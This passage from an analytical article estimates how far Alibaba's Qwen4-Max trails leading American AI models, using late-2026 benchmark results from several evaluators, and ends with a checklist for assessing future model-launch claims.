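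The first outside scores also came out on November 16. TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that Qwen4-Max scored 43 on Artificial Analysis's index, nine points above its predecessor and three below Kimi K3.1 Pro. The leader, Fable 5.2, scored 65.

To turn 43 into months, an analyst would ideally find an American model from earlier in the year with the same score on the same version of the index. Without one, it is possible to work backward from the leaders' recent pace. GPT-6 Astra's 57 dates from September 3 and Fable 5.2's 65 from November 9, so the best score rose by eight points in 2.2 months, or about 3.6 a month. If it had been rising at that rate before September too, the leaders passed 43 about 3.9 months before Astra appeared. Astra was 2.4 months old when Qwen4-Max came out, which gives:

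(57 − 43) / 3.6 + 2.4 ≈ 6.3 months

The weak point of this estimate is the assumption about pace, which rests on two models. The estimate would be about five months if the leaders' pace before September had been one and a half times the assumed pace, and about eight months if it had been slower by the same factor.

A lag of only three months now looks unlikely, because the best score would have had to rise from 43 to 57 in less than three weeks before Astra appeared. This raises the lower end of the overall range from three months to four, so the range is now **four to nine months**.

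Fable 5.2 widened the gap between Qwen4-Max and the top of the index from 15 points to 22. The wider gap barely affects this range, because American models had passed 43 points well before November.

The coding estimate stays the same because coding makes up only a quarter of the index, so Qwen4-Max could beat K3.1 Pro at coding, as Alibaba said, and still finish three points behind it. Vals AI, which also tests models independently, published a more favorable ranking the same day. It placed Qwen4-Max 11th with 63.2%, the best position a Chinese model had reached there. The model took over an hour per task.

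### November 23: Arena

On November 23, IT之家 published Arena's rankings for the launch week. Qwen4-Max entered the agent ranking in 18th place with a score of 7.3%, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 3.9% but far behind Fable 5.2 at 27.4%. If Qwen4-Max's margin of error is similar to Fable's ±3 points, its lead over K3.1 Pro could be due to chance.

Qwen4-Max ranked 18th partly because three new American models entered above it the same week. Without them, the same score would have placed it 15th. No American model on the list gives a useful date for estimating the lag. Opus 5.5 was well ahead at 19.1%, but that shows only that the lag was more than 1.8 months. The overall range stays at four to nine months.

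The front-end coding ranking is more useful.

| Model | Rating | What it says about Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,824 ±16 | Clearly behind the leader |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,819 ±11 | Clearly behind a model from September 22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,764 ±8 | About level with a model from early September |
| Qwen4-Max | 1,751 ±16 | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,683 ±9 | Clearly ahead |
| Kimi K3 | 1,659 ±6 | Clearly ahead of July's leader |

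Alibaba's claim held up here. A 68-point lead over K3.1 Pro means Qwen4-Max should win about 60% of votes between them. Fable 5.1 wasn't in the top ten, so Qwen4-Max also beat it, unless Arena had no front-end rating for Fable 5.1. Arena ran Qwen4-Max at xHigh, one of the two settings in Alibaba's release.

These ratings also put the lag in front-end coding between about 2.4 and four months. Kimi K3 took first place in this ranking when it came out on July 16, four months before Qwen4-Max's launch, and it is now 92 points below Qwen4-Max. So no model in the ranking was as good as Qwen4-Max at that time. The lower figure comes from GPT-6 Astra, which was as good by early September. That figure is uncertain because Astra's 13-point lead is within the margin of error.

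That supports Alibaba, but it makes a two-month lag in coding as a whole less likely. Chinese models have tended to be especially good at building web pages. GLM-5.2, for example, beat Anthropic's Opus models in this ranking but fell well behind them on CAISI's private programming test. If Qwen4-Max is two to four months behind at building web pages, its likely strong point, it is probably further behind in other kinds of programming. This raises the lower end of the estimate to three months and leaves the upper end unchanged, so the revised range is **three to eight months for coding**.

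### November 26: GDPx

GDPx, SemiAnalysis's set of very hard specialist tasks, added little to the estimate. Kan and colleagues reported that GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3% and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came fifth with 10.9%, the best result from outside OpenAI and Anthropic. Gemini 4 Neon came sixth with 10.1%, so no Chinese model scored higher than 10.1%.

Even a score of 10.1% would put Qwen4-Max about nine points behind the leader, or roughly 2.7 standard errors if the results are independent. It is therefore well behind on this kind of work, as the index had already suggested. Estimating the lag requires an older American model with a similar score. The obvious candidate is Opus 5.5, which scored 12% when the benchmark came out at the start of November, only about four more tasks than 10.1%. But Opus 5.5 dates from September, which is too recent to help, so neither range changes.

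Kan and colleagues also call Terminal-Bench 4.0 saturated. Alibaba used that benchmark to show how many tokens its new model saves. If much of the evidence for the coding claim also came from it, that evidence is weaker than it looked on launch day. This is another reason not to lower the upper end of the coding range after the good result at Arena.

### The estimate in early December

By December 5, Qwen4-Max was 19 days old, which adds about half a month to both ranges.

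| Date | New evidence | Coding, months behind | Overall, months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 16 | Alibaba's claim at face value | 2–3 | Not stated |
| November 16 | Record of earlier claims | 2–8 | 3–9 |
| November 16 | Artificial Analysis index | 2–8 | 4–9 |
| November 23 | Arena | 3–8 | 4–9 |
| November 26 | GDPx | 3–8 | 4–9 |
| December 5 | Passage of time | 3.5–8.5 | 4.5–9.5 |

These ranges are wide for nearly three weeks of evidence. The outside tests showed fairly clearly which models were ahead of Qwen4-Max in November, but they included few older American models for comparison. The overall range depends mainly on one index and an assumption about pace. The estimate uses no results from Epoch AI or CAISI, whose methods are better suited to measuring a lag.

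Catching up will probably take longer than the backward-looking figures suggest. Artificial Analysis' *Alibaba Cloud* lists Qwen4 Max at 43 and the September version of Qwen3.8 Max at 34, a gain of about 3.6 points a month. At that rate, Alibaba would need six months to reach Fable 5.2's 65. Artificial Analysis also lists Qwen3.7 Max, released on May 19, at 29. If that score is on the same version of the index, the gain since May is about 2.3 points a month, and Alibaba would need more than nine months. Both estimates could be badly wrong, because labs improve in jumps and Alibaba's latest jump came with a new architecture.

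A score on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs, would change the coding estimate most, because CAISI has already run the test on American models from different months. Opus 4.6, from February, scored 60%. If Qwen4-Max scored about the same, its lag at launch would be nine months or more, which is outside the estimated range. If it scored well above 80%, it would beat every model in CAISI's July results, including Mythos Preview from April, and the lag could hardly be more than seven months. But CAISI might hesitate to run the test because it would have to send its private tasks to Alibaba's servers.

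### A checklist for the next launch

1. Write down the exact claim, including the domain and the rival models it names. Use the developer's own words where you can, not a headline.
2. Look up when each rival came out and whether its lab has released something better since.
3. Count how many of the reported benchmarks the new model leads. Give less weight to saturated benchmarks and to ones the developer wrote.
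4. Compare the number of attempts, reasoning effort and harness for each model, and check that customers can buy the version that was tested.
5. Find the earliest American model (or the earliest from whichever lab leads) that did at least as well on the same version of the same test. Its age is the lag.
6. Extend the upper end of the range to allow for past revisions, which have been as large as five months.
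7. Keep separate ranges for the named domain and for overall ability, and write the date and your confidence next to each.
8. When a new result arrives, ask whether it compares the model with older rivals or tests a different kind of work. If it does neither, it probably shouldn't move the range.
9. Decide in advance which result would prove the estimate wrong, and look for it a month after launch.
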